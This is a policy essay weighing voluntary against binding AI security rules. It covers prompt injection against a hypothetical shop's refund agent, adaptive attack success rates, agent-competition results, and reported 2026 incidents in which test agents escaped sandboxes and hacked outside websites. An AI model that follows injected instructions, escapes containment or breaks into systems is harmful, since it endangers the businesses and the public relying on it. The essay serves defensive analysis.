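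Better security protects a firm partly by driving attackers to other targets, which doesn't reduce total harm. A framework that half of all firms follow may therefore do much less than half the good it would do if every firm followed it.

Even groups that prefer voluntary measures accept part of the case for binding duties. Salivio (2026) reported in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* that American trade associations from energy, finance, healthcare and other sectors asked the government in a May 2026 letter to work with industry on voluntary practices. In the same letter, they argued that cyber risk is now deeply interconnected across sectors.

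The firms with the weakest security are often the least able to afford to comply with a new rule. If the shop's agent carries an expected loss of only £100,000, the £300,000 control prevents £80,000 of harm, so requiring it leaves society £220,000 worse off. Lawmakers usually handle this by exempting small firms. Supporters of binding duties can't easily accept that, because an attacker looking for the weakest participant would find it among the exempt firms.

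It is probably best to put the expensive duties on suppliers. If the company that provides a shop's model spends £300,000 on a control and has a thousand similar customers, that is £300 per customer. The shop would still have to take cheap measures, such as capping refunds in its payment system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar division, calling on governments to require model developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. An AI company has some interest in rules that also bind its customers, but the division is still sensible.

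### Compulsory testing

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced American models can hack. Morgan Plummer, a vice president at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the House hearing on 2 December that mandatory safeguards for frontier developers were the easiest way to tackle safety and accountability. According to White, the possible safeguards were testing requirements, incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. Plummer also wanted legislation to protect evaluators and give them enough access to check that safeguards work and to follow the pace of development inside the companies.

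Several politicians also want binding duties. Johnson reported that Democrats at the hearing signalled they would investigate AI firms and push for new rules. In October, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had urged the Trump administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the government's voluntary arrangement for access to models with a compulsory National Security Agency review, backed by penalties, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.

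These proposals concern frontier developers. A test of a model's hacking ability measures how much the model could help an attacker, but not how well the developer guards the weights or whether a customer's agent will act on a malicious email. Anyone who accepts the argument about weak firms would need to support other duties as well.

Critics expect compulsory testing to turn into box-ticking. A firm facing inspection has good reason to spend money on what the inspector checks, and it may produce a long test report while leaving its agent's permissions far too wide. In the earlier calculation, a £300,000 measure is worth buying only if it removes at least 30% of the risk. If firms comply only on paper, a rule can easily remove less than that and cost more than it saves.

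Plummer's demand for access partly answers this, because evaluators who can look inside a company and choose their own tests are harder to satisfy with documents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes independent examiners inside the companies, modelled on the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. This could work for a handful of frontier developers, but no government will place an examiner in every business that runs an online shop.

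Lobbying can also weaken a rule before it passes. In testimony to the US Senate, Harris (2024) warned that technology lobbyists change the "shalls" in a bill to "mays" at the last minute. Such a law would require less of organisations than the voluntary UK Code requires of those that choose to comply with it.

### Compulsory incident reporting

Nicholas Leiserson heads a cybersecurity centre at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. According to White, Leiserson told the hearing that regulators may fail to spot or act on threats to private companies because the current reporting rules leave gaps. He wants the government to implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 law overseen by CISA. Without it, he said, private-sector incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way", meaning that the government would have only a narrow view of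 them.

The reasoning about shared losses also applies to reporting attacks. A firm that reports an attack pays its lawyers and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to other firms that can now block the same attack. So firms will report fewer attacks than would be good for everyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also argue for stronger information-sharing requirements, using the Hugging Face incident as their example.

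Businesses object that they already report too often to too many people. An American bank may have to tell its financial regulator, several states and its investors about one breach, on different forms and by different deadlines, while the same staff are trying to stop the attack. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the White House has promised a strategy to unite what it calls a "patchwork" of cybersecurity regulations and reduce the burden on industry. In their letter, published by the American Fintech Council, the trade associations asked the government to build on established guidance instead of "duplicating or fragmenting existing efforts".

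This is a good argument against adding another form, but a weaker one against compulsory reporting, because a government could accept a single report and pass it to every agency that needs it. A single report would also help with Leiserson's complaint that too little reaches the government. Agencies would still have to agree on what to ask. EPIC wanted officials who harmonise the rules to count harm to consumers as well as to businesses, which might mean keeping some questions that firms would like to drop.

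### A compulsory code for critical industries

Beck thinks the UK Code "should be mandatory for critical industries, rather than voluntary". The gap between an organisation's own losses and the losses to society is probably widest in those industries, since an outage at a hospital harms patients and one at a power company can harm whole towns. Many of these organisations are also large enough to pay for compliance.

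A regulator couldn't enforce the Code as written, because terms such as "proportionate protections" and "withstand" are too vague. Beck also argues in his article that processes built for traditional software won't secure AI, and that even with the Code the industry is repeating old mistakes. If he is right, making the Code compulsory would lead more organisations to follow it without fixing the problems he sees in current practice.

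Binding rules can also keep practices in place after they stop working. The head of UPS told the Reuters conference that fixing a flaw might once have taken seven days, and that this is now far too slow. If a legislature had written a seven-day deadline into law a few years ago, firms could now comply with it and still be exposed for most of a week.

Supporters reply that a regulator can keep the number up to date. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that cybersecurity matured by turning best practice into adaptable rules, and that engineers want "clear rules, not endless ambiguity". But a clear rule such as "patch within seven days" goes out of date, while "patch promptly" stays current only because it doesn't specify how fast the firm must act. A regulator that revises the number every year can keep the rule fairly clear and fairly current, if it has the staff. The decade-old PHP flaw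 suggests that even a dated rule would have some value, because attackers still exploit old flaws.

### The EFF's narrower proposal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, would accept new AI security law if it is narrow. In *EFF to Lawmakers* (September 2026), Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly say that legislation should address the immediate risks shown by the 2026 agent incidents and close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". Their concern is tests and tasks that are highly likely to cause harm, whether a developer or a deployer runs them. They have in mind long-established precautions, such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring.

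The EFF returned to the subject in November with *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, in which McKinney and Python (2026) blame the incidents on companies that skipped basic precautions while testing frontier systems connected to the internet. The agents breached numerous outside websites, including the Australian healthcare system's, and because of poor monitoring the developers missed most of the breaches until long afterwards. McKinney and Python think basic security protocols would probably have prevented the breaches. The objection that binding rules lock in outdated practice is weaker against a rule requiring such protocols, because the companies had not met even older standards.

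The EFF opposes licensing schemes for AI because it thinks they would entrench the biggest companies. It wants rules on generative AI to be "narrowly focused and proportionate to actual harms". A compulsory government review like the one in Warner's bill could work as a licence if the reviewing agency had the power to block a release. The EFF has also opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws or punish states for passing them. That position rules out one easy way to end the patchwork of state laws, which is to replace them all with a single federal law.

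The EFF's approach suits frontier developers better than the many firms that only use AI. It would cover the online shop only if answering customers' emails counted as a task with a high likelihood of causing harm, which it probably wouldn't. The shop could keep running its refund agent with no spending limit.

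## The case that the frameworks miss attacks specific to AI

Beck's complaint that processes built for traditional software won't secure AI points to a third view. On this view, an organisation could follow a framework in full and still be open to attack, whether the framework is voluntary or binding.

The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. It requires companies to reduce cybersecurity risks from general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category defined mainly by how capable a model is. But Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that neither the Act nor its non-binding compliance guidance specifies what kind of mitigation is required, or how much.

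The third view depends on there being attacks that ordinary security doesn't cover. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment by the accountants Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, counts a flaw as specific to AI if it exists only because the system uses AI. A weak password on the online shop's order database is an ordinary software flaw, while the refund agent following instructions in a customer's email is a flaw specific to AI. The assessment warned that traditional practices may not be enough for AI, but its evidence was thin because real cases were scarce in early 2024. Its 23 case studies mix actual attacks with theoretical demonstrations.

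### The 2025 audit

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the gap in three texts. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is a general guide to managing risks from AI. The AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is an EU checklist on the ethical use of AI.

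Five researchers read the texts line by line and noted any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation implemented it as written. They logged 136 concerns. Four industry experts then checked a subset, and a concern in that subset was kept only if at least three of them accepted it. The researchers found that the NIST text leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

To get this figure, the researchers first rated how likely each concern was to cause trouble and how bad the trouble would be. A matrix adapted from US Army risk management turned the two ratings into one risk level. A "likely" problem of "critical" severity, for instance, counts as high risk, and a "seldom" problem of the same severity counts as medium. The gap score is then

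gap score = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns logged

This formula gives the share of the researchers' concerns that they considered serious, not the share of risks that a framework fails to address. It counts every concern as unaddressed because the researchers logged it. If NIST rewrote the passages behind all 29 of its medium- and low-risk concerns and changed nothing else, the text would be better, but its gap score would rise to 100% because only serious concerns would be left.

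The published scores don't match the paper's own counts either.

| Framework | Concerns | High or extremely high | Score from these counts | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The paper's discussion gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%. The three texts' recalculated scores are nearly equal, so they give no basis for calling the ICO toolkit the worst.

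Two of the paper's other metrics have similar problems. The paper reports that ALTAI has the highest average "root cause" score, 0.33 against 0.25 for the other two frameworks. Each root-cause score is one category's share of the total risk, so the average depends only on the number of categories. ALTAI's concerns fall into three categories and the others' into four, so the averages would be a third and a quarter whatever the texts contained. ALTAI also has the highest "attack vector" score, at 0.51. Squaring each category's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces that score and the other two (0.29 and 0.30). The metric therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are in one category, which has little to do with how exposed anyone is to attackers.

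None of the three texts the paper audits is a security checklist. The paper accepts that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI had other purposes, but reasonably objects to organisations using them as security guides anyway. All three texts predate the Cyber AI Profile and the UK Code, so the audit is not evidence against either. Many of the paper's examples also have little to do with attacks on AI. Britain's exam-grading algorithm and a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car had no attacker, and the SolarWinds and Anthem breaches hit ordinary IT systems.

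The five researchers' reading of the texts is more useful than the metrics. They agreed closely about which passages were a problem, and 60 of the 136 concerns were about under-defined processes. Another 33 were about ambiguous wording, such as NIST's undefined "acceptable limits". "Proportionate protections" and "withstand" in the UK Code are ambiguous in the same way. Better drafting could fix many of these problems, but prompt injection is harder to fix.

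### Why prompt injection resists a checklist

Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. On a badly built site, an attacker can type a command into a box meant for a surname, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and security teams have known about it for nearly 30 years. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the surname so that the database can't run the surname as a command. An assessor can check whether a site uses these queries, so they are well suited to a checklist.

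In December 2025, the NCSC warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, which it resembles. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, so it can't reliably tell instructions from data. Developers can label untrusted text, screen incoming messages for attacks, or train the model to prioritise its owner's instructions, but these measures all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

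He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that has special privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who doesn't. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". So he advises assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and using ordinary code to limit the consequences. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

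The frameworks do cover prompt injection, but they have no defence to recommend that is equivalent to the parameterised query used against SQL injection. David C aligned his advice with the ETSI specification that preceded the European standard, and the UK Code's provision on permissions is consistent with that advice.

### How well the defences hold up

Published defences can look much stronger than they are, because their developers often test them against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time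 against most of the 12.

Two of the defences label or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model to its task. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark got past them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The UK Code requires testing before deployment, but a shop that tested with only the fixed attacks could record a 1% failure rate and think it had done well, while knowing almost nothing about how its agent would cope with a persistent attacker. However, Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break, and a small-time fraudster might not make the effort.

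The best public data on whole agents comes from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants planted text in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To win, they usually had to get the agent to do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability didn't reliably predict its resistance, and its family and training seemed to matter more.

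Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are per attempt, including clumsy ones, and a real attacker can keep trying.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. In another Gray Swan test, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts the figure was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded over 99% of the time, so some targets were evidently much harder to break than others.

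An agent's vulnerability also depends on its task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts to attack the next model, Opus 4.6, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers got through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. An assessor who looked only at the model would miss this difference.

Those models are now old, and newer ones do better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found in September that two earlier automated attack methods had no successes against frontier models. In October OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness to injections hidden in outside content at 97.13%, as Cross reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

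The attacks are also improving. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced an automated attacker, which the company built partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. The technical paper, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that this attacker clearly outperformed humans on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. Defences had improved too, since the attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks, but the model developers don't seem to think they have solved the problem either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan ran its competition repeatedly during 2026 and that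 several frontier labs are co-sponsoring a large public bug bounty on prompt injection.

### What limits on the refund agent achieve

Suppose the shop's agent resists 97.13% of malicious emails, and criminals send it 1,000 of them in a year. About 29 will work. If the agent can refund £900 at a time, the shop could lose £26,100. With the £50 limit, it loses at most £1,450. To get the same result without the limit, the model would have to resist about 99.84% of the attacks. (The shop's real rate could be very different, since criminals' emails won't resemble OpenAI's tests.)

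David C mentions a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A customer can't issue refunds, so an agent reading a customer's email couldn't either. It could only prepare a refund for an employee to approve. This is much safer if the employee reads the request properly, but the shop would lose much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

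Permissions also can't prevent harmful uses of an allowed action. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that sorts email marks an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Marking messages as read is part of the agent's normal work, so access controls wouldn't block it. The shop's agent presumably needs to close complaints once it has dealt with them. If it works through the whole inbox in one session, instructions in a hostile email could lead it to close other customers' complaints unanswered, and the refund limit wouldn't stop it. Handling each email in a separate session, with access only to that customer's records, would prevent this particular attack.

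Checklist items can therefore still be useful against prompt injection, as long as they concern the system around the model. For example, "An agent that reads strangers' messages has no tool that a stranger shouldn't control" is nearly as easy to check as the use of a parameterised query. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls for standards with measurable specifications that organisations can apply consistently. These would cover model weights, training data, limits on what agents may execute, and how agents communicate with each other.

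### The argument that old standards were enough

Satya Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, draws a very different lesson from the 2026 agent incidents. He argues that they happened because the testing environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted their keepers, and that cybersecurity standards that are years old could have prevented them. In his view, the same measures would make the world safer whether or not the newest models live up to the claims about them. He thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime, so he isn't defending a purely voluntary system. But if he is right, the main problem is that companies don't follow the security advice they already have.

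Other accounts of the incidents, including the EFF's, mostly support Chilson. Like him, The National Interest (2026) traced OpenAI's case to human decisions, such as turning down the model's safety limits for the test and giving the agents a tool that could reach the internet. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left three models with internet access, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Checking that a test network has no route to the internet is long-standing advice.

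OpenAI's case fits less well, because Axios also reported that the agent escaped through a zero-day in its sandbox. No standard could have required OpenAI to patch a flaw nobody knew about. Older security practice allows for such flaws by assuming that any one barrier may fail, putting another behind it, and monitoring the traffic between them. These measures might well have contained the agent, but that is a weaker claim than saying a routine check would have prevented the escape.

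The incidents also provide little evidence about prompt injection. No outsider planted text to fool the agents, so these were failures of containment. The shop could meet every old standard on patching, passwords and network access and still have an agent that follows instructions in a customer's email.

Thallam and the frameworks' critics can both be right if ordinary controls mostly determine how far an attack spreads, while weaknesses specific to AI let some attacks start. Thallam's diagnosis extends beyond the testing failures only if most serious harm depends on an ordinary mistake, such as an open network route or an account with far too much access. For the critics' view to matter in practice, attackers would also have to seriously damage organisations that had made no such mistake, by getting an agent to misuse access it needs.

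That second kind of damage will probably grow as organisations give agents more authority. An agent that only answers questions about delivery times is easy to contain. But one that approves suppliers' invoices has to read documents written by outsiders and be able to make payments, so the shop can't remove the dangerous permission without giving up the agent's main use. If the damage does stay small, getting organisations to follow the existing advice will bring most of the benefit, and rewriting the frameworks can wait.

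## Whether organisations take part and keep their promises

Existing advice can do more good only if more organisations follow it. Organisations don't have to tell anyone when they adopt the UK Code or the Cyber AI Profile, so the best evidence of adoption among ordinary businesses comes from surveys.

### Ordinary organisations

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covered businesses, charities and educational institutions. Its fieldwork ran from August to December 2025, seven to eleven months after the government published the Code. According to a summary by the testing and certification company Intertek, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those had practices or processes for managing the security risks specific to AI. Among charities, 25% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 27% of those had such practices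 or processes.

Among UK businesses that were using or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it, which is only about 7% of all UK businesses. The 24% figure is probably lower than the share among AI users, because businesses that are only considering AI have nothing to secure yet. If half the group already used AI, and none of the rest had any practices, the share among users would be 48%.

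The 2024 consultation's figure of 47% of businesses without AI-specific practices came from an earlier survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*. The research company that ran it telephoned 350 businesses, 50 in each of seven sectors. Stedman, who works there, explains that the team picked sectors where it expected heavy AI use, along with critical infrastructure. IFF Research (2025) reported that 68% of the businesses used AI and the other 32% planned to. It also found that 90% had at least one governance or risk-management arrangement for general cyber security, so most of the firms without AI-specific practices already did some security work but hadn't extended it to AI.

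The two surveys can't show whether AI security practices have become more or less common, although the figure was about 50% of firms in the earlier survey and 24% in the later one. The earlier survey sampled firms from sectors chosen for their likely use of AI or their importance, while the later one covers businesses in general. The next edition of the breaches survey will allow a fairer comparison if it repeats the question.

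Neither figure measures how many firms follow the Code. A one-page policy against pasting customer records into a chatbot would presumably count as a practice, as would a full programme of testing and access limits. Firms also differ in how much of the Code they need. A shop whose AI agent handles refunds needs most of the provisions, which a shop that uses AI only to write product descriptions can do without. Survey researchers would learn more about exposure by asking firms whether their AI can send money, delete records or email strangers, and what limits they have set on it.

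### The 2023 White House commitments

Frontier developers are easier to study because there are few of them and they make their promises in public. In 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and label AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

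Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and news reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

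The average score was 53%, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them. Without the four labelling indicators, it falls to about 47%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The three indicators were whether a company described how it secures the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who need it. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from the data-analysis firm Palantir. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scores zero and 22.9% if it gets the full marks shown in the paper's tables. The overall average of 53.3% is also correct only if Palantir gets full marks here, so the researchers probably intended 23%. Either way, at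 least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company could guard its weights well without saying so publicly, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Some signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the low scores. At least one company had documented each of the three measures, and a thief would learn very little from a statement that only certain staff can access the weights.

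Many software companies run a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The average score for rewarding outsiders was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. These results are harder to excuse because a bounty can't attract reports if nobody knows about it, so a company with no public evidence of a bounty usually doesn't have one. Salesforce had a bounty programme but got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

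On information sharing, all 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum, which takes little effort and is easy to announce. They qualified by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments worked, because a company might have taken the same steps without them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better.

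### The 2026 testing framework and accord

The Trump administration has since added two voluntary arrangements. The first is the August 2026 framework for testing models' hacking ability before release, which an executive order called for on 2 June. Stanciuc reported that a White House official said the deadline had been met and talks on next steps were under way.

Meeting the deadline shows that officials did their part, but it doesn't show whether developers took part. If the government or the companies published which models were tested and when, outsiders could check participation by comparing those dates with the release dates. The detailed results would probably have to stay confidential, since a list of what a model can break into would help attackers.

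On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company's own controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the problems it finds get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

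The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways, after three of the six disclosed such incidents. They will meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirement and leaves open whether its measures should eventually become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

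The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, though the FTC could treat a false claim of compliance as deception. Some of the promises would be much easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models in training and use | Whether the company describes them | Whether they work |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Whether the team exists | What it found, and whether anyone fixed it |
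| An independent outside auditor | Who the auditor is and what it may publish | Any findings the contract keeps confidential |
| An independent board committee | Its members and its written duties | Which warnings reach it |
| No unintended hacking by models | Break-ins that somebody reveals | Break-ins that nobody notices or reports |

The board committee is probably the easiest promise to verify. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are listed on the stock market and already publish who sits on their board committees. Finding out whether bad news reaches the committee is much harder. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If somebody had passed those warnings on to a board committee, it might have acted on them.

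Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had also made the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71% in the scoring by Wang and colleagues. On protecting model weights, however, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 67%, Google 33%, and Meta and Nvidia zero. The 2023 commitments at least included an explicit promise to protect the weights, while the accord's four layers are mainly about monitoring what a company's own models do. The layers would help against theft of the weights only if the company counted it among the risks it was controlling for.

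In a follow-up by the government, a federal AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which drew on Reuters. The meeting adopted no rule. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories of any such pledge publish a report six months later on what they had done for each commitment, which could be used to check whether the companies had kept their promises. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

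### How CISA's playbook works

Information sharing asks less of a company than an audit does, because the company needs to reveal only the details that would help other defenders. The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the US agency CISA published in January 2025, explains how to do this for attacks on AI. It is for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments, though anyone can send in a report. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist of what to report:

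- what happened, how the organisation found out, and how confident it is that an attacker was responsible
- technical traces such as internet addresses, file hashes and times
- the model's name, version, source and developer, and any agents or outside platforms connected to it
- who suffered harm, how badly, and which outside systems the model may have been able to reach
- what the organisation has done about it, such as restoring an earlier version of the model
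- the attacker's techniques, including the hostile prompt and the model's response to it

CISA accepts incomplete reports and asks its partners to share "early and often", because the cause of a problem in an AI system can be hard to find.

The online shop could send CISA the email about the broken lamp, the agent's attempt to refund £900, and the name of the model it rents. It would mark the report under the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of labels for who may see shared information. Red means only the named recipients may see it. Amber means recipients may share it with people who need to know in their own organisation and, unless the sender forbids it, among its clients. Green means they may share it with other defenders but not publicly, and Clear sets no limit.

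CISA then checks the report, combines it with others, removes identifying details and adds information from other sources. It may share the result with companies, other agencies and foreign partners, as far as the label allows. It can also warn other victims, publish advice on spotting the attack, or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's servers.

The shop's report would be less useful to other firms than a report on ordinary malware. Defenders can automatically block a known file or a malicious internet address, but an attacker can reword a prompt injection in a minute, so a filter that looks for the lamp story will miss the next email. Other shops would benefit more from knowing which trick worked, on which model, and which limit stopped the payment. People have to read and act on that information, so it spreads more slowly.

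### The legal protection for sharing

The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects organisations that share "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical information about threats and weaknesses, or "defensive measures" against them. The agency CISA explains that regulators can't use the shared information for enforcement, the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege. The Act also shields companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and from antitrust claims when competitors share with each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). In return, companies must remove personal information that the recipients don't need.

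The Act therefore already provides part of the confidentiality that defenders of voluntary frameworks want, though it covers information about AI only if the information counts as an indicator or a defensive measure. The text of the hostile email the shop received probably qualifies, but an admission that a manager had removed the refund limit to save staff time may not. That admission could be the most useful part of the report for other shops, and it is also the part a plaintiff would most like to see.

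Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but he told Roll Call that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from an update that names threats such as distillation attacks, a form of model extraction.

Congress has struggled even to keep the Act in force. It first expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its ten-year term. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. It lapsed again for a few days before a renewal was signed on 3 February. That renewal ran to 30 September 2026 and covered the earlier gaps retroactively, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Another law, approved on 2 September, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026) reports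 in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that on 8 December the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again. The bill would fund the government until 19 March 2027.

The main obstacle to a long renewal is a dispute over online speech, rather than opposition to information sharing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support one without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A Democratic colleague accused him of confusing the Act with the agency. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. The House version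 of the bill had one, but the Senate version did not.

These lapses are a rough test of the claim that firms won't share without legal protection. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) calls the Act a foundation of cyber defence, and the Congressional Research Service warned that some kinds of exchange could collapse without it. But Daniel said in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have put off new participants. This is one person's impression, from a group whose members had already decided to share. The lapses were also short, and members may have guessed that Congress would cover them retroactively. A company considering joining for the first time in October 2025 couldn't be sure of that, and its lawyers might well have told it to wait.

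### Participation in automated sharing

The longest record of participation comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that passes indicators directly between members' computers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviews it every two years. The record shows what can happen to a voluntary scheme after the first few years, although the service isn't specific to AI.

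The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Membership fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the amount shared dropped sharply and then recovered. A single member accounted for most of each change. In 2022 a federal participant that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing. In March 2024 a private security platform joined, and that year it supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. It added more than four million indicators to each of two collections, leaving at most about 2.3 million from everyone else.

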